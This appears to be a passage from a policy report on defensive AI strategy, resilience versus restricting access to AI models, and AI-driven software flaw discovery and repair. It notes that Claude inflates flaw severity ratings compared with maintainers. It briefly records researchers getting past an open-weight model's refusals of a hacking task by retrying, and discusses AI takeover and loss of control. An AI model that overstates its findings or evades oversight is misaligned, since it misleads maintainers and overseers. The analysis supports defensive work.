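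- **Without "decentralized":** An authority builds the defenses and may itself become the danger. Buterin's evidence comes from COVID. Government-funded research may have caused the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures produced a lasting political backlash.
- **Without "acceleration":** Society gives up large benefits, and whoever breaks the rules most cleverly gets ahead. Buterin accepts that restraint sometimes works, and cites the success so far of nuclear nonproliferation, but thinks it can't work forever.

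The virus's origin is the weaker part of the COVID argument. It remains disputed, and a laboratory accident would count against dangerous research whether a government or a private company paid for it. The slow recognition of airborne spread is better evidence, because many people relied on one institution's mistaken judgment.

Decentralization is the hardest element to defend as a general rule, because some protections seem to need somebody in charge. In the worst case Buterin described to 80,000 Hours, each person infected with a virus infects 18 others. Stopping that virus with a perfect vaccine alone would require about 94 percent of the population (1 − 1/18) to be immune. Buterin hopes for nasal vaccines that a village could make and people could give themselves. Those would remove practical obstacles, but voluntary uptake could easily fall short of 94 percent.

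Buterin relies partly on clean air to close the gap. In an imagined outbreak in 2042, 60 percent of people wear a mask when a pocket detector finds the virus and stay home if they test positive. This stops the outbreak because filters have already slowed it. Even if these precautions completely kept that 60 percent from catching or spreading the virus, each case would still infect 40 percent as many people as before. Filters would first have to bring the number of people each case infects below 2.5. For a virus that starts at 18, that is a sevenfold reduction, but Buterin told 80,000 Hours that filtration could plausibly halve the number or do somewhat better. Against a virus that contagious, his voluntary measures would probably need help from a coordinated vaccination campaign.

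The arguments for decentralized and government-run approaches are more evenly balanced in disease surveillance. Buterin wants many independent groups to test wastewater and search public posts for signs of illness, so that no government could hide an outbreak. This is an advantage over relying on a single national agency. But somebody has to pay for testing even in years without outbreaks, and a public budget is the obvious source.

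Differential access gives vetted defenders a capable AI model earlier or with fewer restrictions than everyone else. This directly conflicts with decentralization, because a company or government has to decide who qualifies, and it may choose badly or favor its friends. Releasing the model to everyone would remove that power, but also the defenders' head start.

Buterin's position is less absolute than the slogan, since he calls centralized control a spectrum. He told 80,000 Hours that many neglected protections against disease would need no authoritarianism and "maybe at most $5 billion of government money." In an emergency, he would even support a temporary, internationally controlled cut in the world's computing power. A better test may be how much harm a bad government could do with a defense it inherited. It could do a great deal with a list that determines who may use the best AI, but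 very little with air filters in schools.

### Money, programs and results

Balvi, the program's best-known fund, was financed with a joke cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu. In 2021 Buterin received a large gift of the coins and gave much of it to CryptoRelief, an Indian COVID charity. He expected the charity to raise at most $25 million from the coins, but it raised about $470 million. By his account, CryptoRelief spent more than half of that on the pandemic response and India's biomedical infrastructure, and another part went to Balvi, then a new fund. Balvi's share must therefore have been less than $235 million.

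Balvi requires the projects it supports to be open source. According to *My techno-optimism*, Balvi has funded research on disinfecting air with ultraviolet light, air-quality work in India and Sri Lanka, cheap tests, better masks, vaccine developers including PopVax, and EPIWATCH, which looks for early signs of epidemics in public data. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the money had accelerated the field "by quite a bit", but he gave no figures.

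Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses, opened a program called def/acc in 2024. Its cofounder Matt Clifford had co-led the first international AI Safety Summit. Participants received living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for a business partner and an idea, then 12 weeks of help raising money. In return, Entrepreneur First got an option to invest $250,000 in each company. It could decline to invest, and an investment would not show that a company's product works.

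In the fall of 2024, Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers, held a "d/acc Discovery Day" with speakers on biology, physical defense, cybersecurity, information and brain technology. One of Buterin's aims was to build a coalition, and he reports that people from these fields took a genuine interest in each other's work, though he is not a neutral observer. His 2025 essay also lists signs of progress, such as zero-knowledge proofs in government identity systems and growing recognition of the value of clean indoor air. Many people worked on these before d/acc existed, so it's hard to tell how much d/acc contributed.

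Buterin has continued to promote the idea behind d/acc under other names. In May 2026, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom. Such statements are inputs, as are conferences and grants. Better measures of success would be how many buildings have cleaner air because of a Balvi grant, or how many days of warning EPIWATCH has given before official reports.

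### Can the program pay for itself?

Nielsen likes d/acc but thinks it leaves open how to make safety more profitable. Safety is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. He argues that the makers of COVID vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

Buterin replied in 2025 with proposals for funding public goods. The most elaborate, called deep funding, asks jurors to compare how much two projects contributed to a third, because people are bad at judging a project's value to the whole world. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 of them or 200,000. AI models make the comparisons jurors don't have time for, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight. Deep funding might divide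 money more sensibly, but it doesn't raise any. Buterin's proposal to make owners of hackable equipment liable for the damage comes closer to answering Nielsen, because it would give them a reason to pay for security.

Nielsen also doubts that open-source software decentralizes power as much as Buterin hopes. Anyone may legally modify an open-source browser, but very few people have the skill and time, so almost everyone depends on its makers. AI could help by rewriting software on request, but Nielsen expects only a partial improvement, because specifying exactly what one wants is also a rare skill.

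### Can AI favor defense, decentralization and democracy together?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, doubts that AI will favor defense, decentralization or democracy. AI could speed up research in every field at once, and a single field that favors attackers might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Copies of one AI system could also cooperate so easily that a single owner could run much more of the economy than any company does today. And it may be easier to train an AI to manipulate voters than to protect them from manipulation.

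Buterin told 80,000 Hours that strength in one field can compensate for weakness in another. Cannons made castles obsolete, yet it isn't clear that war as a whole favors attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. He worries more about the transition, when old defenses have failed and new ones aren't ready. His argument works best when defenders can choose the field. Secure software would stop an attack that depends on hacking but wouldn't cure anyone infected with an engineered virus.

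Buterin shares some of Dai's concern about decentralization. If two rival AI systems have capabilities of 100 and 80 and both double, the leader's advantage remains 25 percent. But if the leader's strength helps it improve faster, so that it triples while the other doubles, its advantage grows to almost 88 percent. Buterin therefore thinks a world of many competing AIs could easily be unstable. In the long term, he hopes people will merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces, which is far more speculative than anything in his four fields.

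Nielsen worries most that some technologies may be both ruinous and easy to make once somebody discovers how. If they exist, he sees no workable protection except never making the discovery, and building defenses can't provide that. In that case, d/acc would need some form of restriction alongside it. Buterin accepts that society may have to slow down particular fields.

### The argument with the accelerationists

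Other critics think d/acc is too cautious. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology to advance as quickly as possible. Buterin debated one of its founders, Guillaume Verdon, who heads the computing company Extropic and is known online as Beff Jezos, in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), an episode that Andreessen's firm, a16z, posted in April. According to a16z crypto's summary of the debate, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, d/acc differs from e/acc in calling for enough care to avoid concentrated power and loss of control.

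Much of their disagreement depends on whether anyone can steer technology. If no one can, prioritizing defensive projects achieves little. Solar power and the recovery of the ozone layer suggest that steering is possible, although both took decades and relied heavily on governments. An accelerationist can also object that regulators would use a preference for some technologies as an excuse to block the rest.

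People who worry about AI safety have the opposite concern, that AI companies will describe whatever they are building as defensive. Buterin has some sympathy with this, saying that when he recommends something to Ethereum developers, they often change perhaps 10 percent of what they do and relabel the other 90 percent. He thinks a slogan needs "teeth", enforced by people who care more about its goals than about profit. That requires somebody to decide which projects count as defensive, and a decentralized movement has no obvious person to do it.

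## Why might resilience outlast restrictions on AI access?

Buterin's case for defense depends partly on distrust of central power, but there is another argument that even someone who trusts governments completely could accept. A restriction on a dangerous AI capability has to cover everyone who could obtain it. That group grows as the capability gets cheaper, but a repaired software flaw stays repaired however many groups have the capability.

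### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

The best AI model costs more to train almost every year. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, investment in AI training has doubled annually for nearly a decade. But matching an older model's performance gets cheaper because training methods, data and chips improve. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of about three each year. By 2024, an estimated 29 organizations had used more computing power to train models than GPT-3 required.

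Suppose the first developer of a dangerous capability spends $100 million on training. If the cost of matching that capability falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches $100,000 after ln(1,000)/ln(r) years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after two years | Time until the cost is $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $11 million | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | $2.8 million | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | $390,000 | 2.5 years |

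If spending on the best model keeps doubling, the best model after 3.9 years would cost about $1.5 billion. By then, at the middle rate, a small business could afford the capability that the best model had at the start.

The rate at which the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls is very uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that data from 2012 to 2023 suggested it fell by a factor of about 3 each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists similar figures, including a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

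Newer studies tend to find faster declines in the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) put models that had taken different tests on a common scale and found higher rates than earlier studies, though broadly consistent with them. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least computing power developers needed to reach each level of capability. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a weighted average factor of about 60. The middle row of the table uses a factor of 6, which is between the older estimates and these.

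The direction of the trend is much better established than its speed. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, gives a best guess of 10 times a year for the rate, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At 2 times a year, the cost of the capability in the example would take ten years to fall to $100,000. At 50 times, it would take 21 months.

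These rates also measure only computing power, which is part of the cost. Cheaper chips would make the dollar cost fall faster, but researchers' salaries don't shrink in the same way. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In one set of experiments described by Epoch AI, replacing an older type of neural network with a modern one cut the computing needed by a factor of about 6 in a small run and 26 in a run thirty times larger. A group with $100,000 might therefore benefit less from the same discoveries than a large company, and the last part of the fall in cost could be slower than the table implies.

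An attacker doesn't have to train a model if somebody has published a suitable one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes the organization's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer hardware trailed the best models by a year or less. For anyone who can use such a model, the relevant cost is the price of a good gaming computer.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

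Toner concludes that policymakers need to distinguish two kinds of target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most capable at the time. For example, a government might want to limit how many countries can build the world's largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice to engineer smallpox at home. Even if the best model of 2030 is far more capable, that won't make the older ability less dangerous.

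Training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which a government has some hope of noticing. But Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement. Preventing terrorist misuse means keeping a fixed level of capability out of reach, and eventually a similarly small number of chips will be enough to reach it.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which gave governments something physical to control. Toner asks what would have happened if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept falling. At first, inspectors could have watched large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would have become more invasive and less effective.

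One reply is that frontier models still matter for misuse, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner accepts that this can work to some extent, in some cases. But she sees it as one way to use the time before a capability spreads, and a poor reason to try to stop the spread altogether.

### Adaptation buffers

Her adaptation buffer is the period between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Much of the preparation doesn't involve AI. Her examples include helping power and water companies rework their security, planning for recovery from a large cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment.

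Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability with limited restrictions, such as a lag before anyone releases an open equivalent of a new model. The other is to recognize a capability earlier. AI companies have begun running uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and a worrying trend in the results can give early warning. When OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, she concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

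Suppose a capability appears in a closed model in January and in an open-weight model in July. Defenders who start in January have six months to prepare. If tests had warned them the previous August, and the open-weight model's developers had then delayed its release from July to November, defenders would have had 15 months. The warning accounts for five of the extra nine months and restricts nobody's access, but defenders gain that time only if they act before the capability exists.

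The latest measurements put open-weight models roughly four to seven months behind closed ones. Across a wide range of tests, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, or six by a stricter standard. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI put the hacking lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The true gap may be larger, since public tests understate it by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models*.

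### How to interrupt harm after a capability has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* offers a way to look for protective measures that could be put in place during a buffer. Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures into avoidance, which acts before the harmful use; defense, which acts after the use but before the initial harm; and remedy, which acts after the initial harm.

In one example, a criminal uses a language model to write spear-phishing emails tailored to each recipient. He targets employees of an arms manufacturer because he wants secret files he can sell to a foreign government. He already has access to the model, and none of the following steps removes that access.

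- **Avoidance:** The manufacturer makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find, so he has fewer people to write to. A credible threat of prosecution may also put him off.
- **Defense:** He sends the emails anyway. Training and automatic warnings help employees to recognize them. Very few employees can open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval, so fooling one person may gain him nothing.
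- **Remedy:** He gets the files and sells them. But the manufacturer had put false documents among the real ones, and the buyer can't easily tell which to trust. The government also gives experts reasons not to work for the buyer, since copying a weapon often takes knowledge that nobody has written down.

Several mediocre measures can greatly reduce damage when combined. Suppose, using invented figures, that avoidance prevents half of such attempts, defense stops 80 percent of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed. The expected damage is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 percent of what it would have been. This calculation assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, which might not hold, because a criminal clever enough to get past the training may also be better at spotting false documents.

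The framework is a tool for generating ideas, and Bernardi and colleagues say they make no claims about the merits of the particular measures. They want governments to forecast risks, choose responses, carry them out and then check whether they worked. The last step is easy to neglect, but without it a society could use up its buffer on training courses that don't stop anyone from opening malicious emails.

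Advocates of resilience also argue that a society able to cope with misuse can keep more of AI's benefits than restrictions would allow. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists who want to fight disease.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's case against denial

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan make a broader case against relying on access restrictions. They are responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action, including rules that stop companies from selling some products. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

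One objection to restricting access to AI is that it depends on a single chokepoint, access to capable models. Nuclear nonproliferation had a physical chokepoint because weapons need enriched uranium. But the main techniques for building AI are well known, and a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the restrictions. A society that had neglected its other defenses would then suffer more than if it had never relied on restrictions.

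They also expect a government that tries to keep access restricted to become steadily more intrusive. Controls on chip exports are a modest step, but they do little about models that people can already download or use online. To prevent misuse, the government would have to restrict open-weight models and then online access to capable closed ones. That would require licenses, which would give officials a continuing say over which models, and perhaps which research, anyone could publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of denying access to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or limit where AI researchers may travel.

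Advocates of resilience cite encryption as their main precedent. The US government feared it would help criminals hide their communications from law enforcement. Officials limited exports, proposed backdoors that would let the government read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. If the government had succeeded, it would have weakened a technology that now protects almost everyone.

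The encryption example is good evidence that officials can misjudge a useful technology, but weaker evidence about catastrophic misuse, because encryption mainly protects information and doesn't give its user a new way to kill people. Their example of bomb-making instructions is closer. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have banned all such instructions on the internet. The version that became law covered people who knowingly helped a crime by providing them. This narrower rule targeted intent, but it can only punish people and can't undo what they published.

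Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that software tools have long been able to find flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, including attackers. Defenders also used them, and often benefited more because they had deeper access to their own systems. Society adapted without restricting the tools, though there was some harm along the way. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds were once able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

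The escalation argument is strongest when a government wants to deny a capability permanently. A government that only wants an extra year has less reason to keep tightening its rules, because it expects them to fail eventually. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well. They disagree with moderate supporters of denial mainly about how useful a delay of a few months would be.

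### What denial can still do

Delaying access to a model by a few months can matter a great deal. Suppose that power companies need 12 months to repair a dangerous class of flaw, and that attackers will get a model capable of exploiting it in six months. A further six-month delay would remove the six months of exposure, and a permanent ban would add no more protection against that flaw. The benefit depends on the companies continuing to make repairs during the delay, which is far from certain.

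Governments can also renew restrictions as AI improves. Keeping one capability away from everyone gets harder each year, but a government could instead aim to keep the public a year behind the best models. Regulators would then mostly have to deal with the fairly small number of developers near the frontier. Bernardi and colleagues agree that controls based on relative performance may stay feasible for longer than those based on an absolute level. Every capability would still spread eventually, but with some warning. However, the developers near the frontier include foreign companies that publish their weights, and a government can't simply order another country's companies to wait.

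Restrictions might even slow the fall in cost. In the earlier example, if the cost fell 6-fold a year instead of 16-fold, the $100,000 version would arrive 1.4 years later. Better protection of research secrets could help slow the decline, as could limits on distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. But to slow it a lot, a government would probably have to control what researchers publish, which is the kind of intrusion Kapoor and Narayanan warn about.

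Releasing a model also changes access much more suddenly than a gradual fall in cost does, and nobody can undo a release. Built-in safeguards may do little to reduce its impact. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it occasionally refused a hacking task, but the researchers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. A developer who waits can still release the model later, when defenders are better prepared.

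The argument for denying access is strongest when the harm is irreversible. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections, and technicians can rebuild damaged computer systems, but nobody can bring back people who have died in a pandemic. The precedents for resilience come largely from harms that people survived and learned from, such as early internet worms, which spread between computers and caused billions of dollars in damage. Repeated failure is a reasonable way to learn how to improve web browsers but a terrible way to learn about engineered viruses. Bernardi and colleagues themselves warn that some risks could do permanent damage before society adapts.

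Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on limiting access to materials and equipment to defend against biological attacks, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This counts as resilience because it doesn't restrict the attacker's use of AI, but it can fail much as denial can if those supplies become easier to get. Michael O'Hanlon notes in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* that biological laboratories, like computers, lack the large and distinctive facilities that make arms control easier. He considers control difficult but not hopeless, and also supports screening DNA orders.

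Resilience also has weak points, because it relies on many separate organizations. If 99 percent of 5,000 hospitals, schools and power companies install a fix, an attacker still has 50 to choose from. That may be tolerable if the attacker can damage only one at a time, but with an infectious disease, a failure in one place can affect everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan say that investing in resilience would be far less burdensome than enforcing strict nonproliferation, but they don't estimate the cost of either.

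Part of the dispute comes from how supporters of nonproliferation describe their position. Toner finds that many of them, when she presses them, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time, which is close to her own view. They are often at least as worried about AI systems escaping human control as they are about terrorists. She thinks they emphasize terrorism because it sounds more respectable, and that this makes them seem to favor permanent and invasive controls. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues, however, as seriously proposing to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely.

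### The limits of Toner's argument

Toner does not extend her argument to an AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves escape human control. She is much less confident that preparation would be enough in that case. People have long experience of adapting to criminals using new tools, but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. Restrictions on frontier systems might also be more useful against a takeover, because the danger would presumably come first from the most capable systems.

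Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand important decisions to AI because doing so seems more efficient. They suggest requiring human approval for some decisions and, as a remedy, removing harmful AI systems from their positions. That remedy would work only if people still had the power to remove them.

Very fast progress could make the strategy fail even against ordinary attackers. Toner considers the danger of several threats arriving at once, and also a case in which a new technique suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. If those models were already on thousands of private computers, attackers could use the technique as soon as it became public, and defenders would have almost no buffer.

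## Can defenders find and repair software flaws before attackers use them?

Defenders using AI can now find software flaws much faster than people can repair them. Repairs can keep up when a well-staffed organization fixes its own product, as Mozilla does with the Firefox browser, but they have fallen far behind in free software that volunteers maintain. Once a repair is released, hospitals, power companies and other organizations still have to install it.

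### The life of a flaw

Someone first has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, and report it privately to the software's maintainers so that attackers don't hear of it. The maintainers then write and release a repair, which every user has to install. AI speeds up discovery most. It can also draft the repair, but people still have to check the finding, agree on the change, test it and install it.

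Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) traces a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, from discovery to repair. The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024, but it couldn't work out how anyone would exploit it or how to fix it. On July 30, 2026, at the foundation's request, the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's models. Twelve days later, on August 11, a Calif researcher found a way to exploit the flaw, which under certain conditions lets an attacker run code on a server without a password. The repair took another 71 days, partly because it required major changes to PHP's core, and came out on October 21.

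OpenAI's researchers found the flaw on the same day as Calif, and the security company Wiz also found it independently, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. An attacker with a similar model might have found it too. Details leaked on October 20, so the maintainers released the repair a day early. By then, OpenAI, Wiz, the network company Cloudflare and others had used the two months to prepare protections for sites that had not yet updated. Versions 8.1 and older will get no official repair, so anyone who runs them will stay exposed until they upgrade.

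### Discovery

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested both finding and repairing software flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs so they could count how many the contestants missed. Seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The average repair took 45 minutes. In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 percent.

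The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 repairs for real flaws, all in Java programs. The teams repaired none of the six real flaws they found in C, an older language common in operating systems and devices. Six is a small sample, though, and the systems did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 a task. In its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task could be repairing a flaw, proving that one exists, or assessing someone else's bug report, so $152 is not the cost of a repair. The final round used $359,000 of computing, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws repaired. That overstates the cost for a single user, because seven teams were searching the same code.

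Planted flaws are also an imperfect guide to real ones. After the contest, the teams had to adapt their systems to find real flaws and write readable reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By March 2026, they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux.

General-purpose AI models have since become good at the same work. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Soon afterwards, Mozilla used a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 flaws in a single release.

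Finding flaws no longer takes a professional, either. Max Justicz, a robotics executive whose hobby is security, gave an OpenAI model some code in which he had once found a flaw and asked it to find others at least as bad. He told Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, that in two hours the model found a severe flaw that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular operating system. He reported it, and the maintainers fixed it. He spent about $5,000 finding several such flaws, which plenty of criminals could afford.

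### Confirmation

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving its model Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software while withholding it from the public. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software for flaws, and the backlog in that work starts with confirming that the flaws are real.

By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source projects. Six outside security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and judged 94 percent of those to be real. The firms reproduce each flaw, assess how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the pace of the whole process.

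The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a much worse experience. Of the 34 reports they had published from Anthropic's scanning service, they decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). So only about a quarter of the reports they had assessed were real vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, thinks this casts doubt on the 94 percent figure. But both figures could be accurate, because the scanning service sends reports without human review, and a bug can be real without being useful to an attacker. Human review evidently removes many false alarms that maintainers would otherwise have to check themselves.

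AI models also tend to overstate how severe flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. When nearly every report has a high or critical rating, the ratings are little help to a volunteer with limited time who must choose which flaw to repair first.

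Outsiders have limited means of checking these claims. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the company's first status report because Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He also noted that almost nothing had been repaired. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. As a partial solution, it publishes a hash of each finding, a kind of digital fingerprint that anyone can check against the details once they are released. This guards against later changes to the record, but outsiders still can't judge whether a finding matters until they see the details.

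### Repair

OpenAI has a comparable program called Daybreak. By June 2026 it was already trying to repair flaws as well as find them, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). One part, Patch the Planet, pairs OpenAI's models with engineers from Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest. They reproduce each problem, discard duplicates and test a repair before offering it to the maintainers.

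The table gives the companies' own counts. Partner figures for Glasswing come from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), and those for Patch the Planet from Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026).

| Program | Found | Confirmed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source search, November 2026 | 37,966 | 6,009 | 629 |
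| Glasswing partners and Anthropic together, October 2026 | Not given | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet, October 2026 | 1,995 | Not given | 466 |

Google has similar tools, Big Sleep for finding flaws and CodeMender for repairing them. In 2025 it announced that Big Sleep had found 20 flaws and that CodeMender had contributed 72 repairs to open-source projects, but those figures are too old to compare with the others.

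These numbers measure different things, and none of them measures how many machines have installed a repair. The 135,000 flaws come mostly from a survey of 33 partners that checked their own systems. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, but that is an extrapolation and may well be wrong if the partners who answered were the ones with the most to report. The 466 are repairs that maintainers accepted, out of 679 that OpenAI's program had written.

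Anthropic's count of 629 repairs is uncertain. Its public list of individual findings marked only 217 as fixed, while VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the main public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so any count is too low. Still, every count puts repairs in the hundreds, compared with tens of thousands of findings.

The backlog of unrepaired flaws is growing. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 97 of them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. By November, it had reported 5,087, and maintainers had repaired 629. The share repaired doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number still waiting rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those five months, Anthropic reported flaws more than six times as fast as maintainers repaired them. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years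 to clear the backlog even if no more reports came in. Some reports are false alarms or duplicates that need no repair, so the real wait is probably shorter.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several maintainers told the company they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to slow down. Companies that fix their own code have moved faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic scanning product repaired more than 2,100 flaws using a weaker model than Mythos. These companies employ engineers and don't have to persuade a stranger to accept a change. The difference suggests that the backlog comes mainly from a shortage of people, which money could partly relieve.

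AI-written repairs don't remove the need for those people. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 changes that maintainers had accepted through Patch the Planet and found 21 regressions, or problems the changes had introduced. That is about one for every six changes, even after engineers had checked them. Sixteen broke a function of the software, four broke its compilation or tests, and one slowed it down. The company says none weakened a security protection. Overworked maintainers therefore have good reason to read a repair before accepting it, and hospitals have good reason to test one before installing it.

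### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between a flaw becoming known and its repair being installed on the machines that have it. Publishing a repair can itself make the flaw known, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines changed, and work out what was wrong. If the change adds a check on the length of a message, for example, then an overlong message probably did something harmful before, and still does on machines that have not been updated.

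This used to take skill and time. AI makes it quicker. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, pointed this out when it changed its disclosure rules (ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*).

Suppose that 10,000 machines run a flawed program, and that every two weeks half of those still exposed install the repair. If attackers need four weeks to work out an attack from the repair, 2,500 machines will still be exposed by then. If AI cuts the four weeks to two days, about 9,060 will be. If half of the exposed machines updated every week instead of every two, that number would fall only to about 8,200. To get it back to 2,500, half of the exposed machines would have to update every day. For most software that means automatic updates, since people don't install updates that quickly by hand.

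Keeping a repair secret for longer would not solve this, because somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime. In Anthropic's list, findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Part of that rise may be due to the timing of updates, since Anthropic updates the list in occasional batches. But VulnCheck had warned that others might find the same flaws, and the PHP case also suggests that this happens.

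Researchers have responded by shortening the time they give maintainers before making a flaw public, which was customarily 90 days. For serious flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days, and Project Zero will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Anthropic will negotiate a different schedule for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

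A shorter deadline puts pressure on a company that has been ignoring a report, but it does little for a volunteer who already works every evening. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told ITPro that maintainers would eventually "just burn out and give up." Anthropic's practice partly supports him. When it announced the 30-day rule, it was also giving maintainers an extra 30 days on serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit. If many maintainers can't meet the old deadline, the new one will mostly mean that more flaws are published without repairs, unless maintainers also get help.

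In June 2026, around 20 organizations, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, launched Akrites, a shared team that handles reports and emergencies for critical open-source projects (*Policy Pulse* (2026)). It is too early to judge how much it will help.

So far there is little sign that attackers are using the flaws Anthropic has found. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 that VulnCheck traced. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the danger was overstated. But attackers would also have exploited few flaws if defenders had repaired them in time, and the count is weak evidence about the thousands that remain private.

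### Giving defenders a head start

Differential access is meant to give vetted defenders time to work through this queue before the capability spreads. This is a temporary form of denial, because the developer refuses the model to most people, including many with honest purposes. Someone who favors resilience can support it without expecting the restriction to last.

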